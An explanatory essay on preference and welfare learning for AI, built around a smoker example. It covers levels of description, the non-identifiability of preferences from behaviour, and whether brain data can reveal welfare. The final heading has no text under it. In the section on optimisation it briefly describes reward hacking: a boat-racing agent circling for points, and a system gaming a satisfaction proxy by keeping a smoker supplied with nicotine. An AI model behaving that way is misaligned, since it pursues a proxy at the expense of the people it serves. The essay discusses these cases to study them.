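# How much detail a learned model of human welfare and values needs

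## What it means for a model of welfare to need more detail

In AI research, a model of human welfare is a procedure, usually learned from data, for estimating how well a person's life goes for that person or what would make it go better. A system that advises people or acts for them has to rely on such an estimate. Many AI systems base it on what people choose and say. Philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about whether a model also needs data about brains, bodies or finer physical facts. They disagree partly because the word "need" covers several different requirements.

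### One smoker at five levels

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) is about inferring what people want from what they do. It uses the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette.

At the behavioural level, a description of the smoker includes what she said, the cigarette she lit, how many packs she buys, when she smokes and how often she has said the same thing before. Her conflict appears only at the psychological level, where the description includes a craving, a wish to be rid of it, a belief about her lungs and some regret the next morning. These terms belong to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, and we need them to ask whether she meant what she said.

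A computational description gives the procedure that turns her situation into an action. It might include how steeply she discounts a benefit twenty years away, how much value she attaches by habit to the cigarette after coffee, and what happens when habit and planning conflict. Two smokers who say the same things and smoke the same number of cigarettes a day can follow different procedures. One weighs the risk and discounts it, while the other smokes out of habit without weighing anything. A rise in the price of cigarettes would probably affect them differently.

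The neural and bodily level adds nicotine binding to receptors in her brain, carbon monoxide in her breath, and perhaps a small tumour that nobody has found. The tumour matters a lot to how her life will go, but nothing she has said, believed or done so far reflects it. The physical level, below that, describes the state of every particle in her. In principle this description would give the best predictions about her, but nobody can measure that state or compute with it, and the description has no terms for cravings, promises or cigarettes. Each step down the list adds some facts and obscures others.

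### Marr's three levels

The best-known scheme of this kind comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated three sets of questions about any system that processes information. Boza reproduces them in *Marr's Levels of Analysis*. The computational level covers what the goal of the computation is and why it is appropriate. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the system encodes its input and output and what steps it takes to get from one to the other. The level of implementation covers how a physical thing carries out those steps. For an adding machine, the computation is addition, the representation might be Arabic, Roman or binary numerals, and the implementation might use gears or transistors.

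Marr's three levels only roughly match the five used for the smoker. His implementation level corresponds to the neural and bodily level. His algorithmic level corresponds to the smoker's computational description, which contains the discounting, the habit values and the rule for settling between them. His "computational" level, which covers the problem and the reason for solving it, belongs mostly to the psychological description, where her aims are. "Computational level" can therefore mean her goals in one paper and her discount rate in another. All three analyses have to explain behaviour, and Marr has no separate level for particles. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, add that Marr's levels are levels of analysis, not of size. Going from an algorithm to its neurons changes the question about the same system, whereas going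 from neurons to particles moves from a whole to its parts.

They also stress that answering Marr's "why" requires looking outside the system. Their main example is a network in the brainstem that turns signals about eye velocity into signals about eye position. Experimenters had recorded both signals, and theorists then inferred that the network performs mathematical integration, because the eye's position is the integral of its velocity. The recordings made sense once someone knew what the eye had to do. Interpreting a scan of the smoker's brain would likewise require some account of what the activity goes along with in her life.

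Bechtel and Shagrir also contrast Marr with the Bayesian modellers who cite him. Marr wanted to find the function that a system actually computes, while the modellers describe the function it should compute and assume that the actual one is close. The two functions may differ greatly for someone who smokes against her own wishes.

### Supervenience and multiple realisability

It can seem obvious that a complete model of welfare must go down to physics, since people are physical. Philosophers call the underlying idea supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another if no two things can differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a perfect forger, whose copy of an El Greco matches the original in every microphysical detail. The copy must then also match in colours and shapes, though not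 in price. For welfare, the thesis is that if the smoker's life is going worse than another woman's, the two women or their surroundings differ physically in some way.

The claim that welfare supervenes on physical facts is compatible with almost any view about how much detail a model of welfare needs. Every difference in welfare may come with a physical difference even though most physical differences, such as one more oxygen molecule in a person's left lung, leave welfare unchanged. The claim also doesn't identify which physical differences matter. According to the entry on supervenience in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, such a claim states that one set of facts constrains another but doesn't explain why.

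A more useful question is whether welfare also supervenes on one of the coarser levels. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind*, if two people could be exactly alike in their actual and potential behaviour and still differ morally, then moral features depend on something more than behaviour. For welfare, the test is whether two smokers could match in everything they do and would do while one was worse off. If so, a behavioural description leaves something out in principle. Bodily data might be worth having even if not, because no learner sees everything a person would do. For example, a breath test for carbon monoxide measures the body, but it may be the cheapest way to establish the behavioural fact that a smoker smoked today.

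The relevant facts may also lie outside the person. Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes a man who strongly wants not to be deceived but is, and never finds out. On one of the theories Parfit discusses, the deception makes his life worse. If that theory is right, even a perfect scan of his brain would not reveal the harm.

Multiple realisability is the thesis that one mental kind can have many different physical bases. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain although their nervous systems differ greatly, so pain cannot be identical to any one kind of brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes a case from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn in which a pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, rushes to a phone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows what he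 saw and what he intends can predict the next digit. An account of his neurons and muscles covers only one of indefinitely many ways to learn the emergency number and press the key, so the generalisation behind the prediction holds only at the psychological level.

This argument from multiple realisability doesn't show that brain data are irrelevant. David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim replied that a mental state can have one physical basis in humans and another in molluscs. Temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy in a gas and something else in a solid, and physicists still count it as a textbook reduction. A model of human welfare has to work on humans, so octopus pain is no objection to measuring human pain in the brain. Terence Horgan raised the harder possibility that the physical basis of a mental state varies from person to person, or even within one person. The evidence for such variation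 is contested. In one famous experiment, researchers redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the auditory cortex, and the animals could still see to some extent. The entry on multiple realisability in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports the sceptics' answer that the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. For a learned model, the practical issue is whether the link between a brain signal and a mental state is stable enough across people and over time to be useful, which it can be even if the two aren't identical.

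### Inputs, variables and target

Suppose a phone app takes in the smoker's messages, keeps a running estimate of her craving, and predicts whether she will smoke before midnight. The input is behavioural, the variable inside the model is psychological, and the target is behavioural. A researcher could replace the messages with a brain scan and change nothing else, or keep the messages and predict her answer to a life-satisfaction question instead. The claim that we need brain data is about inputs, the claim that the model has to represent craving is about variables, and the claim that welfare is really pleasure is about the target. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

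Studies often use two kinds of brain data as inputs. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, and electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. To judge whether an input improves a prediction, researchers often use R², the share of variation in the target that a model predicts. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than guessing the average. On people the model hasn't seen, R² can be negative, which means the predictions are worse than guessing the average.

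In formal work on preferences, a policy is the rule that determines which action an agent takes, or with what probability, in each situation. A reward function scores outcomes or actions and represents what the person wants. The planner is the procedure, rational or biased, that turns the reward function into the policy. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) defines irrationality as the planner's departure from a perfectly rational one. An observer who knew the smoker's policy and her planner could work out her reward function, but not from the policy alone.

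Researchers therefore have to assume a planner. The most common assumption in machine learning, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), is Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility:

P(*c*) ∝ exp(EU(*c*))

A model that treats people's mistakes as random error assumes that they choose better options more often than worse ones. The smoker's thousands of cigarettes then become strong evidence that she prefers smoking, and the model leaves out her regret. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* objects that people depart from optimal choices more systematically than this, and that treating these departures as random risks wrong conclusions about what people want.

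A reward model differs from this kind of reward function. It is a neural network that scores new outputs, and developers train it by showing people pairs of outputs and recording which they prefer. Its training target is therefore people's judgements, which may or may not track anyone's welfare.

### Three theories of welfare

The right target depends on what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the three-way division of theories of welfare that Parfit made standard.

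Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. They would want to know how pleasant the smoker's cigarettes are, how unpleasant withdrawal would be and how much pain lies ahead. The psychological level therefore matters, and so does the neural level if valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state, has a measurable basis in the brain. The usual objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences she liked without her knowing that they weren't real. Many people think plugging in would be a mistake.

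On desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. These theories owe much of their standing to welfare economics. Pleasure is hard to measure because it is inside people's heads, so economists turned to preferences, which they took choices to reveal, and focused on the level of behaviour. But the smoker's desires conflict. Parfit imagines an injection that causes an extremely strong desire, every morning, for another dose. The dose brings no pleasure, the supply is unlimited, and going without would be very painful. If welfare were the sum of fulfilled desires, giving someone this addiction would benefit her. Parfit finds that implausible and prefers to count only global desires, which are about a whole life or a considerable part of it. The smoker's wish to quit is plausibly one of them, and we would not find it by counting her choices. Other desire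 theorists appeal to what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. On their view an undiscovered tumour counts, because she would need to know about it.

Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge and being a good parent, and his examples of bad things include being deceived. If health is on the list, the smoker's lungs matter directly, whatever she feels about them. Many of the other items concern her relations to other people and to the truth, so the relevant facts include facts about her body, her mind and her circumstances. Parfit notes that hedonism and desire theories, in the forms he considers, appeal only to non-evaluative facts, whereas an objective list appeals to facts about value. A learner given hedonism or a desire theory could in principle find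 out the rest by observation, but it could not find out that way which theory to start from.

### Four senses of "need"

A model may need more detail to predict what people will report or choose, such as whether the smoker will light up tonight or how satisfied she will say she is with her life. This sense of need is the easiest to test. Researchers add the finer input and measure how much it improves predictions for people the model has not seen. That improvement is the input's incremental value. If it is zero, the input adds nothing to predictions of that target, given the other inputs and the method, but it may still improve predictions of other targets.

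A model could predict her perfectly without identifying what is good for her. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes an AI that aligns with a person's instructions from one that aligns with her intentions, her revealed preferences, her ideal preferences, her interests or her values. He argues that nobody can settle the choice by studying what people do or believe, since they could be mistaken. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes another smoker, who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. Medical data can establish that his belief is false, but not whether an AI should help him smoke. That depends on a normative assumption about whether to serve the want he has or the want he would have with better information, and no level of description supplies that assumption.

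Finer detail can help a model extrapolate, because a mechanism can stay the same while the habits built on it change. A model that has learned that the smoker buys cigarettes whenever she passes a certain shop will fail when the shop closes. One that represents nicotine withdrawal might still work, and might even predict how she would respond to a patch. But Pylyshyn's pedestrian shows that a coarser description can also extrapolate better. If he has a phone with a different keypad, his intention still predicts the call, while the old sequence of muscle movements does not.

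The most demanding sense concerns what happens when a system optimises the model's output. A model can be accurate on ordinary cases and wrong on unusual ones, and a system that searches for whatever scores highest will tend to find the unusual ones. Gabriel cites an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. He warns that even a proxy that is almost right can have an optimum that is disastrous by the standard its designers cared about. Parfit's injection would be such an optimum for a system that maximised the sum of fulfilled desires. A system that maximised the smoker's predicted satisfaction rating might learn to ask her just after a cigarette. Adding a brain measure of pleasure to the input would prevent this only if the system couldn't raise that measure too, and it might be able to do so by keeping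 her supplied with nicotine.

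## What choices and brain measurements can prove about preferences

To help someone, an assistant has to know which of that person's actions serve their wants and which are mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, usually on the assumption that the agent chooses well apart from some random error. Mindermann and Armstrong's 2018 conference paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, shows that an observer who doesn't know how rational an agent is can't determine its preferences even from complete knowledge of its behaviour, and that favouring simple explanations doesn't help. This result covers only choices, and economists have argued since the 2000s about whether brain measurements could reveal more about preferences.

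### How many explanations fit one policy

In Mindermann and Armstrong's model, a person moves between states and takes an action in each. The reward function R gives every combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1, and all her skill, habit and bias belong to the planner p. If π is the policy she really follows, an explanation of her behaviour is any pair (p, R) for which

p(R) = π

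The observer knows π and the environment perfectly and can already predict everything she will do, so watching her for longer would add nothing. The first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return π. Her behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

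Mindermann and Armstrong call three of the compatible pairs degenerate. The indifferent pair combines the planner from that proof with a reward of zero everywhere, so the person wants nothing and the planner alone determines her behavior. The greedy pair has a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. On this explanation she is perfectly rational. The reversed pair negates both the planner and the reward function of the greedy pair, so she always does what she least wants.

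Reversal works on any explanation, not just the greedy one. If −p is the planner that treats a reward function R as p would treat −R, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

and every reward function that explains her behaviour has an exact opposite that explains it too.

An assistant that guesses wrong could do a lot of damage. Its regret is how much less value it achieves for her than the best policy would have. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible. Her behaviour excludes no reward function, so the assistant can't rule out that this one is hers.

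### Why simplicity does not help

Two accounts of a person's preferences can predict the same behaviour forever, yet an AI that maximises one set of preferences may do the opposite of an AI that maximises the other. Scientists also often face theories that fit the data equally well, and they usually pick the simplest, but the choice between such theories can matter much less. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the same result, describes a theory in which invisible angels move every particle in exact agreement with general relativity. No observation could count against the angels, but this hardly matters because a physicist who believed in them would make the same predictions as everyone else.

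Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K here, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Applying a pair's planner to its reward function yields π, so no compatible pair can have a program much shorter than the shortest one for π. In the other direction, a programmer who already has π needs only a few more lines to write a planner that always returns it, plus a reward of zero. For every compatible pair (p, R), it follows that

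K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where p_π is the indifferent planner and c is a constant that depends on the programming language. The greedy pair needs only a search for the largest value on top of π, and the reversed pair needs two minus signs more. All three are therefore within a small margin of the simplest explanation there is.

The argument assumes a reasonable language, in which c is small. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation of a person has the code "0" and everything else has a very long code, and there is no settled definition of "reasonable" that excludes such a language.

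Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that any explanation people would find sensible is more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their examples is anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers change what they will pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong the bias is for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational. When Slovic and Tversky asked about a puzzle of choice under risk, participants gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible explanation of a person therefore contains information about whoever is judging her rationality, which her behaviour doesn't supply.

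The conference page for *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (NIPS 2018) includes the referees' reports on the submitted draft. One referee considered the simplicity result the main new contribution and saw little new in the regret result, given Everitt's theorem. The same referee called the draft's complexity assumption strong and unjustified, but raised the score after reading the authors' reply. Another complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any human data. Even if the conjecture were false and the sensible explanation were the simplest of all, simplicity could still be an inadequate guide to preferences, because the reversed version of that explanation would be only two minus signs longer.

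### The smoker in numbers

Suppose the smoker lights up 90% of the times she could. Under Boltzmann rationality, the odds that she smokes equal *e* raised to the power of the reward of smoking minus the reward of abstaining. Her odds are 9 to 1, so the difference is ln 9, about 2.2. The table gives versions of the degenerate pairs that allow for chance.

| Planner | Reward for smoking minus reward for abstaining | Predicted rate of smoking | Advice to an assistant |
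|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | +2.2 | 90% | Keep her supplied |
| Reversed: prefers lower rewards | −2.2 | 90% | Keep cigarettes away from her |
| Indifferent: smokes 90% of the time whatever the reward | 0 | 90% | Do nothing |

If she smokes on 90 of 100 occasions, each pair gives the observed sequence the same probability, 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰. An observer who first thought the Boltzmann pair ten times as likely as the reversed one will still think so after 100 or 100,000 occasions.

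Nobody would seriously propose the reversed planner for a real person, but the problem doesn't depend on it. Suppose that on a share *h* of occasions she lights up from habit, without weighing anything, and that on the rest she makes a Boltzmann-rational choice and smokes with probability *q*. Then

h + (1 − h)q = 0.9

If *h* is 0.88, *q* is 1/6 and the reward for smoking is 1.6 lower than the reward for abstaining, so she would rather not smoke. If *h* is 0.70, *q* is 2/3 and the reward for smoking is 0.7 higher, so she would rather smoke. Her preference reverses at *h* = 0.80. Both versions are plausible for a smoker and fit her record equally well, so an assistant that doesn't know how often she acts from habit can't tell whether to bring her cigarettes or keep them away from her.

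A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* suggests that an AI might conclude that someone who drinks coffee every day doesn't really want it and drinks it because of some limitation. It might also conclude that people want heroin, since those who try it go on to seek it, and that people who haven't tried it are making a mistake. The conclusion depends on which behaviour the AI classifies as irrational.

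### What could fill the gap

Many researchers respond by specifying the planner in advance. If psychologists could establish that *h* is 0.88 for smokers like her, researchers could then calculate the reward. Some have built models of people who discount the future hyperbolically, meaning they weigh the near future too heavily and reverse their plans as a temptation approaches. Others have modelled sensitivity to risk or a limited planning horizon. Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the models improve. Researchers can also learn the planner from data, but they then need either examples in which someone already knows what the person wants or an assumption that she is close to rational.

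Asking people directly doesn't remove the need for a planner, because an answer is also behaviour. The smoker may tell a doctor that she wants to quit because she thinks the doctor expects to hear it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Mindermann and Armstrong's result as a weakness of learning from demonstrations, and presents interactive feedback as an alternative. But Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that any algorithm that learns a reward function from human feedback has to assume some model of how people's preferences arise. They tested whether researchers could influence people to express preferences that fit the model better. This may make the inferred reward function more accurate, but it also changes the behaviour it is inferred from.

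Mindermann and Armstrong suggest adding normative assumptions. People routinely judge one another's wants and mistakes, and their judgements often agree, even though the theorem applies to human observers too. People must therefore share premises that they didn't get from observation alone. One such premise might be that regret the next morning counts as evidence against the previous night's choice. That premise would make it much less plausible that she wants to smoke 2.2 units' worth. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few simple premises, combined with data, would be enough.

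Armstrong later proposed to look for preferences inside a person's mental models. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his research agenda as a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the assumptions and leave most of the inference to the AI. The agenda's basic unit is the partial preference, which compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. A questioner would elicit these preferences with short hypothetical questions chosen to change the person's existing views as little as possible. An algorithm would then generalise the partial preferences to new situations, weight them, and add them into a single utility function. Preferences about preferences would raise or lower the weights.

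Suppose the smoker's craving contributes +3 in favour of a cigarette and her fear for her lungs contributes −2. The total is +1, so the function favours smoking. If her wish to be rid of the craving halves its weight, the total becomes −0.5, and the function favours quitting. The answer depends on how much a wish about a craving may reduce the craving's weight, and somebody has to decide that. Armstrong accepts this, and regards the utility function as something the procedure constructs rather than discovers. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent whose preferences are contradictory and incomplete.

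The agenda avoids the theorem because mental models are facts about how a person thinks, and two people with different models could behave alike. Locating preferences in these models is still a normative assumption. The agenda doesn't require brain scans, though they might someday reveal mental models directly. For now, an honest answer to a well-chosen question is probably the best evidence of what someone is imagining.

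### What remains open when the planner is known

Even an observer who knows the planner, meaning how the agent turns rewards into actions, can't be certain what the rewards are. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove how much uncertainty remains under three standard models: an agent who always acts optimally, one who is Boltzmann-rational, and one who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random (the maximum causal entropy model).

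People who make occasional mistakes reveal more about their preferences than people who always choose optimally. Under either of the noisy models, how often the agent takes each action indicates how much better one action is than another. All the reward functions that fit her policy then rank every possible policy in the same order, as long as her environment stays the same. An optimal agent shows only which actions are best, so except in trivial cases, the observer can't work out how she would rank the rest.

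A learned reward function can still fail when circumstances change. Suppose a cigarette makes a smoker cough one time in ten and gives her 0.7 units of pleasure. One hypothesis is that each cigarette does her 1 unit of harm whether or not she coughs. Another is that each cough does her 10 units of harm and smoking is otherwise harmless. Both hypotheses give an expected harm of 1 unit and a net reward of −0.3, so they predict the same choices. If a new filter halves the chance of coughing, the net reward stays at −0.3 under the first hypothesis but rises to +0.2 under the second, so an assistant would give opposite advice depending on which it had learned.

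Changing the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later, has a similar effect. If the smoker gives next year half the weight of this year, a harm of 1 today and a harm of 2 next year affect her choice equally. An assistant that gives next year a weight of 0.9, perhaps because it thinks she is too impatient, would count the delayed harm as 1.8. If a cigarette gives her 1.5 units of pleasure, the assistant would calculate a net gain of 0.5 with the immediate harm and a net loss of 0.3 with the delayed harm.

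Skalse and Abate prove that the problem in these examples is general. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means they rank all policies in the same order and 1 is the largest possible distance. If the environment's dynamics or the discount factor changes at all, reward functions that fitted the same behaviour can be at distance 1 from each other. This holds for all three models, and the discount result requires only that actions sometimes affect what happens next.

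Skalse and Abate also examine what happens when the observer's model of the agent is slightly wrong. The optimal model tolerates no misspecification. The noisy models tolerate a wrong estimate of how noisy the agent is, but not a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of the environment. Under any of the three models, even a tiny mistake about either of these means that the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below any level short of 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as very large.

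These results concern guarantees, and typical errors may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate note that the proof of one of their theorems, on small changes in observed behaviour, relies on agents who care very little about anything, and they expect such agents to be rare. Observers can also reduce this kind of ambiguity by combining observations from several environments. For example, price rises, smoking bans and new filters would all help to separate hypotheses about what the smoker dislikes. Combining environments would not resolve Mindermann and Armstrong's ambiguity, because a reversed planner with a reversed reward behaves the same as the original pair in every environment.

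Skalse and Abate prove that the standard Boltzmann model can be wrong in many ways and still identify which policies are best for an agent, provided the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A smoker who would be better off abstaining but lights up nine times in ten fails that condition. The standard method is therefore least reliable for people who regularly act against their own interests, and they may be the people who most need help.

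### If the observer could see the computation

The theorem about planners assumes that a person's policy is the only evidence. An observer who could follow every step of the smoker's brain activity could reject some explanations. For example, the indifferent planner chooses actions without using a reward. If some quantity in her brain rises and falls with the taste, price and danger of a cigarette, and changing that quantity changes what she does, the indifferent planner is the wrong description of her.

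Reversal is harder to exclude. Suppose the observer finds a quantity *v* for each available action and sees that her brain selects the action with the highest *v*. The observer can describe her as maximising a reward *v* or as minimising a reward −*v*, and both descriptions fit the same circuits at every step. Most people would find the second description perverse, and they could give good reasons, for example that *v* is high when she smiles and says yes. But those reasons depend on a view about what a preference is, and nobody could derive that view from the circuits.

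A real brain probably computes several quantities that could pass for a reward, which raises a more practical problem. The smoker's craving, the strength of her habit and her forecast of regret may all affect whether she smokes. Complete access to her brain could reveal that *h* is 0.88 and settle the arithmetic above. It would not establish that the other 12% of her choices express what she wants and that the habit interferes with it. Someone could argue that her deliberate choices are the distorted ones, because public-health campaigns influence them.

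The theorem in its strict form doesn't apply to an observer with full access to the brain, but part of its conclusion still holds, because such access can show how a person chooses without settling which part of the process counts as their preference. If a few uncontroversial assumptions pick out one part, for instance that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, little uncertainty remains about what the person prefers. Much more remains if beliefs, habits and wants share the same circuits.

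### What a measured signal adds to choices

Real brain measurements are noisy and partial. In *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Zhu (2026) asks when such measurements can support a conclusion about welfare. Zhu wrote the paper as an undergraduate at University College London, and the university's economics journal published it after peer review. The paper's formal argument is short enough to check directly.

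Zhu models a person as two linked learning systems, an actor that chooses and a critic that estimates how good each situation is. Both learn from the difference between what happens and what the critic expected:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at time *t*, γ is the discount factor and V(sₜ) is the critic's estimate for the current situation. In Zhu's simulation, a cue comes ten steps before a reward of 1. At first the error is 0 at the cue and 1 at the reward. After 300 trials it is 0.82 at the cue and 0 at the reward, and withholding the reward gives an error of −1. Dopamine neurons behave similarly in classic conditioning experiments. Before training they respond to the unexpected reward, and after training they respond to the cue that predicts it. Their firing dips when an expected reward does not arrive. A dopamine recording may therefore be a noisy encoding of δ.

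Now take two decision models that give the same probability to every sequence of choices. The probability of choices *a* together with brain recordings *n* is

P(a, n) = P(a) × P(n | a)

The models agree on P(a), so they can differ only in P(n | a). According to Zhu's Proposition 1, choices and recordings together distinguish the models exactly when the models imply different distributions of the encoded signals, given the choices. The proposition assumes that both models describe the same environment, that measurement noise is independent of the signals and behaves the same way under both models, and that the recordings are fast enough to follow the signals. It also assumes that the analyst has chosen in advance a limited family of functions that could link signal to recording.

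The reasoning holds up, with one correction. Zhu compares the distributions one moment at a time, but two models could agree at every moment and still differ in how the signals at different moments are related. Recordings could tell those models apart too, so the comparison should cover the whole sequence. This correction slightly expands the set of models that brain data can tell apart.

The assumption about linking functions matters more, because an analyst who could choose any function to connect signal and recording could often reconcile a model with a wrong prediction by changing the function, much as any reward function can be made to fit a person's choices if the planner can be chosen freely. Zhu shows that if the analyst assumes only that a stronger signal gives a stronger recording, the data can separate models that rank the signals differently but not models that differ only in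 the size of the gaps between signals. If two models imply the same signals and the same links, no amount of brain data will separate them. The proposition also doesn't establish that existing scanners are precise enough to detect a real difference.

Zhu's main example is teenage smoking. In Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction, people who start smoking are following a consistent lifetime plan and are not making a mistake. In Bernheim and Rangel's theory, cues such as the sight of a cigarette can trigger smoking against a person's own long-run interests. According to Zhu, both theories can produce the same uptake, the same response to expected price changes and the same stated wish to stop, but they imply different prediction errors. The evidence comes mostly from animals and from people in scanners looking at pictures of cigarettes. It doesn't measure prediction errors in actual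 purchases, so Zhu concludes that brain data could in principle distinguish the theories but have not yet done so.

The same reasoning applies to the smoker's habit. If deliberate choices produce a signal that habitual ones lack, a brain recording could help estimate *h* and so determine whether the inferred reward for smoking is positive or negative. Researchers have measured value signals in the brain in the laboratory, and response times might provide some of the same information more cheaply.

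### What no measurement can identify

Zhu points out in Remark 1 that choices and brain measurements cannot determine which welfare criterion an evaluator should use. In Zhu's model, a person has a short-run utility and a long-run utility, and her behaviour reflects a mixture of the two. The evaluator chooses a welfare criterion U, which might be the long-run utility alone. U plays no part in producing her choices or brain signals, so the probability of the data is the same whatever U is. Suppose a ban on cigarette displays stops her smoking 100 cigarettes, each worth +1 to her in the short run and −1 in the long run. The ban leaves her 100 units worse off by her short-run utility and 100 units better off by her long-run utility. Data could establish both figures, but not which utility the evaluator should use to judge the ban.

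The remark follows almost immediately from Zhu's model, in which U enters only when the evaluator scores a policy. A hedonist has already chosen U if they object that welfare is pleasure, a real quantity in the brain that a good enough measurement would find. Brain data could help a great deal in applying hedonism, but adopting it takes a philosophical argument.

Zhu sets four conditions for using brain data in judgements about welfare:

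- Measurement: the signal must track the variable that the model names, across many tasks and people, and rival models must not explain it equally well.
- Identifiability: the analyst must rule out competing models with different implications for welfare, or else acknowledge them.
- Openness about values: anyone who calls one brain pattern a "true" valuation and another a bias must state the welfare criterion and defend it.
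- Policy and institutions: a proposal has to deal with fairness, privacy and the legitimacy of classifying people by their brains.

Even when all four hold, brain data may be unnecessary. For example, an economist setting the best tax on sugary drinks may be able to estimate the size of people's mistakes from their behaviour, and a scan would not change the tax. Britain passed its Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which bans sales to people born after a certain date, without using brain data. In its impact assessment, the government valued a year of healthy life at £70,000 and counted the deaths that the ban would avoid. Zhu argues that brain data could have strengthened the claim that cues drive teenage smoking and helped to separate the two theories of addiction. Brain data could not have justified using health as the standard of welfare, or treating two adults born a few days apart differently.

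Older work in economics supports the measurement condition. Zhu takes the point about rankings from Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean, whose 2008 paper on dopamine set out tests that a recording must pass to count as a prediction error. One test is that if winning one prize from a lottery produces a larger response than winning another, the order must not reverse when the same two prizes come from a different lottery. Another is that all fully expected prizes must produce the same response. A signal that fails any of these tests isn't a prediction error under any linking function, so researchers can check part of Zhu's first condition without choosing a function. The tests don't measure whether reward in this sense is good for anyone.

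### The economists' dispute

Zhu's framework reflects one side of an older argument about whether economists should use brain data at all. In 2005, Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec argued that they should, because much behaviour comes from automatic and emotional processes that the usual picture of a person weighing costs and benefits leaves out. If the processes that make people want something can operate independently of those that make them enjoy it, a choice is weak evidence that the chosen thing is good for them. On this view, the smoker's 90% needs an explanation that includes the brain.

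Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer replied in "The Case for Mindless Economics" that economic models predict choices and don't describe the brain, so brain data can neither confirm nor refute them. In standard economics, calling an option better for someone means that she would choose it. Saying that the smoker's choices are bad for her applies a different standard, and Gul and Pesendorfer thought that economists had no special authority to impose one.

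Their position fits Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem well. It fixes the planner by convention: the smoker is assumed to be rational, so her reward for smoking is positive, and "reward" is shorthand for what she chooses. This convention is harmless for predicting cigarette sales, but it becomes a problem when an assistant treats the shorthand as a measure of what is good for her and keeps her supplied with cigarettes. Recommender systems can make the same mistake when they treat impulsive clicks as preferences.

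Gul and Pesendorfer's claim about prediction is strongest for models that predict the same choice in every situation. It is weaker for models that match only on the choices people have made so far. For example, two theories of addiction might both fit all past sales but predict different responses to a ban that no country has tried. Brain data that favoured one theory would then improve a forecast about choices, which Gul and Pesendorfer also want. Zhu makes the related point that evidence about a mechanism gives some reason to extrapolate to policies that the data don't cover.

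Douglas Bernheim took a middle position in a 2009 appraisal of neuroeconomics that he called "critical (but hopeful)". In his work with Antonio Rangel, choices remain the basis for judging welfare, but an analyst may set some aside if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Brain data can supply that evidence, for instance by showing that she failed to process some information. The analyst then relies on the remaining choices and doesn't need to measure happiness in the brain. Zhu's conditions on models and on openness about values draw heavily on this work, although Zhu would also allow criteria not based on choice.

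Bernheim and Rangel's approach would ignore the cigarettes the smoker lit in response to a cue and judge her welfare by the rest of her choices. If *h* is 0.88, that judgement rests on 12 occasions in every 100, and she abstained on 10 of those. An analyst might identify the 88 habitual occasions more accurately from brain data than from her memory. But the analyst would still be the one deciding that a cigarette lit from habit isn't evidence of what is good for her, and Gul and Pesendorfer would ask what entitles the analyst to decide that.

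## Arguments that the psychological level is enough

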